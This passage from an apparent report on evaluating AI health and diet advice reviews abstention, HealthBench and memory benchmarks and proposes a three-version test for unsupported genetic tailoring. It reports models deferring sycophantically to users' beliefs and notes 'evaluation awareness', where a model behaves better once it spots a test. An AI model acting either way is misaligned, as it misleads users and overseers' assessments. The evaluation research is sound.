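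The examples also have to keep the model from learning a shortcut such as "DNA results don't matter". That rule would work for almost every diet report, but it would be dangerous for a patient with HLA-B\*57:01 who is about to start abacavir.

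## How can one test whether a model claims too much about one person?

A developer who tries any of these training methods needs a test that catches both adapting advice to a worthless gene result and ignoring a user's warfarin use. Several public tests cover part of this. A useful check on each is whether it would catch a fluent seven-day low-carbohydrate plan that an assistant presents as "matched to your genes".

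### AbstentionBench and the one-line caveat

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether 20 models recognise questions that they shouldn't answer outright. They collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, which cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
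- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the question leaves out a necessary fact;
- the user's intention is unclear.

For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs.

The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Their reasoning often contained doubts, but they still gave a definite answer.

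*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six newer open models, and the reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining. Neither study covers the models behind today's most popular assistants.

The gene-matched plan would fail AbstentionBench if it had no caveats, because nobody knows which diet suits her genes. But Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstaining. Their judge, a small language model, is instructed to answer only yes or no (*AbstentionOPSD*, 2026, reprints the instructions), and it doesn't grade the quality of the caveat. The plan could pass just by adding "results vary from person to person". An honest partial answer would pass too, so the score wouldn't distinguish them.

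### HealthBench and its rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench is used to grade whole replies to 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics written by 262 physicians, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). A model grades each reply against the rubric, and each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. The survey also describes models' ability to seek context as still unreliable.

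Two of HealthBench's seven themes, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty ("hedging"), are relevant to the diet problem. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) explains that physicians also labelled some questions by the kind of uncertainty involved. Uncertainty is "reducible" if more information or clearer wording would help, and "irreducible" if medicine itself has no clear answer. An assistant needs this distinction to decide whether to ask for her full DNA file.

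OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of the replies:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 64.7 |

HealthBench Professional is a newer test based on clinicians' questions. OpenAI recommends it for the best models because it believes the original HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling", where differences in score are weak evidence of differences in quality. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 43.7 for physicians' replies. The system card has no separate scores for seeking context or handling uncertainty.

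Some other evidence suggests that models have improved at seeking context. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared replies from several models with replies written by other physicians. GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely to fail to ask for needed context than older models or the physicians who wrote replies.

The gene-matched plan's score on HealthBench would depend on who wrote the rubric. A physician who knew the DIETFITS results might include a criterion that deducts points for the genetic claim. Without that criterion, the plan could score well by being clear, asking about medicines and recommending a check-up. Longer replies also tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. At that rate, a 200-character story about her genes would lower the score by about 1.2 points.

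Ruíz Núñez (2026), writing about nutrition advice for people with cancer, proposes flagging serious safety problems separately, so that good marks elsewhere can't offset them. The proposal still needs testing. An unsupported claim about someone's body could have its own flag.

### What the memory tests catch

OP-Bench, the test by Hu and colleagues that showed large falls in scores once models had memory, measures irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. A model grades the first two from 0 to 1. The repetition score is

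1 − average similarity between replies to related questions.

The gene-matched plan could pass all three tests. It is relevant, because she asked about her genes, and it is sycophantic only if she had already said that she needs a low-carbohydrate diet. A model that invented a new genetic reason each time would also get a better repetition score than one that repeated the same honest explanation.

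*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with stored notes about invented users. In 200 cases the notes came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and in another 200 they could lead the model to agree with the user's beliefs. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the model failed a case if any of its three replies scored 3 or more. In a further 100 cases the notes were useful, and the model failed if it didn't use all the relevant ones.

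| Model | Misused unrelated notes | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Missed useful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail, and they counted the worst of three attempts, which raises the failure rates. The rates therefore don't show how often ordinary users would see these failures. For example, the median failure rate for unrelated notes was 53 per cent, but a model that misused a note in only 22 per cent of its replies would fail about that many cases (1 − 0.78³). The researchers do consider the cases about users' beliefs close to real use.

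The 100 cases with useful notes are the best part of the design, because without them the filter would have looked like a near-complete success. When the researchers let through only notes that closely resembled the question, misuse of unrelated notes fell from 50 per cent to zero on average, and deference fell from 88 to 14 per cent. But the share of cases in which models missed useful notes rose from 20 to 97 per cent.

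PersistBench would catch the gene-matched plan if a note recorded her belief that she needs it because of her genes. It probably wouldn't treat the DNA report as an unrelated note, because the report and the question both concern health. If the test's writers had labelled the report as useful, a model could lose marks for leaving it out.

### A proposal: ask the same question three times

The test below is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it on diet advice. It applies the idea behind training on paired examples to new questions that the model hasn't seen in training. Each question comes in three versions:

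- **No personal detail:** a healthy woman who takes no medicines asks whether to try a low-carbohydrate or a low-fat diet.
- **Established modifier:** she asks the same question but takes warfarin.
- **Unsupported trait:** she is healthy and takes no medicines, but a DNA report calls her "carb-sensitive".

The version without personal details shows what the model recommends by default. A model makes an unsupported change if it alters that advice because of the DNA report, and a missed change if it doesn't alter it for warfarin. Its score is

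share of established modifiers it adapts to − share of unsupported traits it adapts to.

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always adapts scores 0, and so does one that never adapts.

Suppose researchers test three models on 100 established modifiers and 100 unsupported traits. All the counts are invented.

| Model | Adapts to established modifiers | Adapts to unsupported traits | Declines to adapt, all 200 | Adapts, all 200 | Difference |
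|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 25% | 75% | 0.30 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0.35 |
| C | 88 | 10 | 51% | 49% | 0.78 |

A safety team that looked only at how often each model declines to adapt its advice would choose B, although B misses 60 of the 100 details that should change its advice. A helpfulness score that rewarded every tailored reply would rank A first, although A changes its advice for 60 traits that shouldn't affect it. C comes second on both measures. But C usually adapts when it should and seldom when it shouldn't, so subtracting the second rate from the first puts it far ahead.

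Overall accuracy could also mislead, because it depends on the mix of questions. If 900 of 1,000 details were unsupported, B would make 105 mistakes and C 102. Their accuracy would be almost the same, even though B would miss 60 established modifiers and C only 12.

The difference gives equal weight to both mistakes, so researchers should always report the two error rates beside it. If a missed modifier did eight times as much harm as an unsupported change, A would be better than B, but C would still be best. A would be better than C only if a missed modifier did more than 25 times as much harm.

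A and B are also too close to rank with this many questions. Their scores differ by 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.10 to 0.20. Ranking them reliably would take roughly 1,900 questions of each kind. C's lead over both is too large to be due to chance.

### What counts as changed advice

Models don't always give the same reply to the same question. If a model with no personal details recommends low-fat 70 per cent of the time and low-carbohydrate 30 per cent of the time, two of its replies will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If researchers asked each version once, they could mistake chance for an effect of the DNA report. They need to ask each version many times and check whether the report shifts the recommendation by more than chance would.

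The change in advice also has to be correct. If a model responds to the fact that someone takes warfarin by telling them to give up all green vegetables, that reply should count as a missed change.

Some models might recommend the same low-fat plan to everyone and tell each person that it suits her genes. Comparing the plans wouldn't reveal the false claim, so graders should also record whether a reply gives the unsupported trait as a reason, and count that as an error even if the plan is the same. Tailoring a plan to practical needs shouldn't count against a model. All three versions of the request should therefore give the same budget, tastes and cooking days, so that these don't cause differences between the plans.

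The wording of the questions can also reveal the answers. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes models trained to abstain on questions about what a robot sees. Their high scores barely changed when the researchers removed the images, because the models could tell from the wording alone which questions had no answer. A diet test should therefore include gene results that matter, such as a diagnosis of phenylketonuria, and medicines that make no difference to the diet. If a simple program that only counts words can tell the details that matter from those that don't, the questions need rewriting.

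### Who decides which traits matter?

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a HealthBench criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases, and in 30.0 per cent of the cases about seeking context.

Physicians disagreed in 13.4 per cent of cases when a question had only irreducible uncertainty, almost the same as the 13.2 per cent for questions with no uncertainty. They disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked information. The first result is encouraging for a diet test because it suggests that experts can agree on how to answer a question that medicine can't settle. The higher rate for unclear questions is a good reason to state her health and medicines in the question, because otherwise some graders will mark a reply down for not asking about them and others won't. Researchers can test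 separately whether a model asks when those details are missing.

Those physicians were applying a criterion that somebody had already written. Deciding whether a trait is an established modifier is probably harder. Several dietitians, doctors and statisticians could read the best trials and label each trait independently, and researchers could keep only the traits on which nearly all of them agree. Insulin resistance would probably be disputed, since the PERSON trial's result was the opposite of the prediction. A good reply about a disputed trait would say that the evidence is unsettled, so replies about these traits need a separate score.

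The answer key also needs a date. If a new trial confirmed a gene–diet interaction, a model that cited the interaction would lose marks under the old key. Researchers should keep the models' replies so they can regrade them when the key changes.

### A model that notices the test

OpenAI lists "evaluation awareness" among the limits of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with users. Three nearly identical diet questions in a row would be easy to recognise as a test, so researchers should put each version in a separate conversation with different small talk. They should also leave some questions unpublished to keep them out of training data. They could then compare the results with real conversations, used with permission. If a model makes far more unsupported claims to users than in the test, the test is too easy to spot.

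A test that asks a single question may also miss how a model responds when a user says "just tell me". Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations, and models failed about as often as they did on single questions. That suggests a simple test with single questions is a good start. But the earlier messages in those conversations either led up to the question or concerned something else, so the study didn't test how models respond to a user who keeps objecting to a correct answer.

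OpenAI's mental health tests come closer to this. A second model plays a difficult user who responds to the assistant, and graders check every reply. A diet test could use the same method. The simulated user would keep demanding a choice, and the assistant would be allowed to name a diet but not to say that her genes favour it. The simulated user who takes warfarin should also push, by saying that she feels fine and doesn't need the warning. The researchers would record the first message in which each model makes the genetic claim or drops the warning.

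### Judges that like tailored text

A test with thousands of replies needs an automated judge, which may have the same weakness as the models it grades. In the research on memory and training described earlier, scoring models chose personalised replies much more often than people did.

*Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani, 2026) tests three ways of giving a model background information for answering questions about fitness-tracker data. A judge model ranked the replies to 10,341 questions on seven qualities, including personalisation, safety and overall quality. It ranked the researchers' own method first about 70 per cent of the time. Three students with medical backgrounds then ranked a sample of the replies.

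The students agreed poorly with one another, and their rankings correlated only modestly with the judge's. But the averages were similar, with the winning method given an average rank of 1.47 by the students and 1.41 by the judge. As with the ten experts who scored nutrition advice, averaging makes the ranking of whole systems more reliable than any opinion of a single reply. PersistBench reports similar agreement, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the judge's ranking of eight models and a ranking from six people.

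Averaging across graders doesn't remove a bias they all share. In the wearable-data study, the judge's average ranks for personalisation were almost the same as its ranks for overall quality. The best method may have been better at both, or the judge may have favoured tailored text. The judge ranked all three methods joint first on safety, so those ranks couldn't distinguish them. Lu and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were factually correct, so a fluent plan with an invented genetic reason could have ranked well.

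Random errors by the judge make good and bad models look more alike. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge was right 88 per cent of the time on a sample that people had checked. If a judge made that many mistakes at random in the three-version test, every score would shrink to 76 per cent of its true value. C would drop from 0.78 to 0.59, B from 0.35 to 0.27 and A from 0.30 to 0.23, but the order would stay the same. A biased judge is worse because it can change the order. If it overlooked half of all unsupported changes because they sounded reasonable, A's score would double to 0.60 and A would rank above B.

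Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the judge narrower questions. The judge could read each reply with every mention of the trait blacked out and report only which diet the reply recommends and which warnings it gives. A program would then compare these reports across versions. A separate judge could check whether the reply gives the trait as a reason. Before trusting either judge, researchers could add one false sentence about her genes to replies that experts have approved. If the judge misses the sentence or prefers the edited replies, it isn't reliable enough to use.

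### What a trial with real users would add

A model could pass the test and still not help anyone. In the nutrition chatbot trial described earlier, language models that had done well in the laboratory showed no consistent benefit. A user might also read "I'd choose low-fat for your budget" and think that a low-fat diet suits her genes.

A trial could randomly assign people who want diet advice to an ordinary assistant or to one trained to give partial answers. Both should offer plans of similar quality and replies of similar length, so that any difference comes from the claims about people's bodies. Researchers should screen out people at high risk, such as those with eating disorders, and tell everyone afterwards what the evidence supports. The trial should record:

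- **Understanding, straight after the conversation:** whether she thinks someone with different genes but the same tastes and budget would get the same advice;
- **Decisions in the following weeks:** whether she starts the diet, buys another DNA test or supplements, and contacts her prescriber if she needs to;
- **Results after several months:** whether she has kept to the diet, how well she eats and how much her weight has changed;
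- **Harm throughout:** problems with medicines, signs of disordered eating, and giving up folic acid or a prescribed drug.

Satisfaction is worth recording too, but not as the main outcome, because a flattering story about her genes might raise it.

Understanding is the easiest of these to study. If 40 per cent of people understood the limit with one assistant and 55 per cent with the other, about 180 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a 1 kg difference in weight would take about 580 per group, if weight changes varied as much as they did in DIETFITS.

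Serious harm is too rare for a trial of this size to measure. If none of 600 users came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200. Developers would still need to test the dangerous cases with invented users and look for reports of harm after release.
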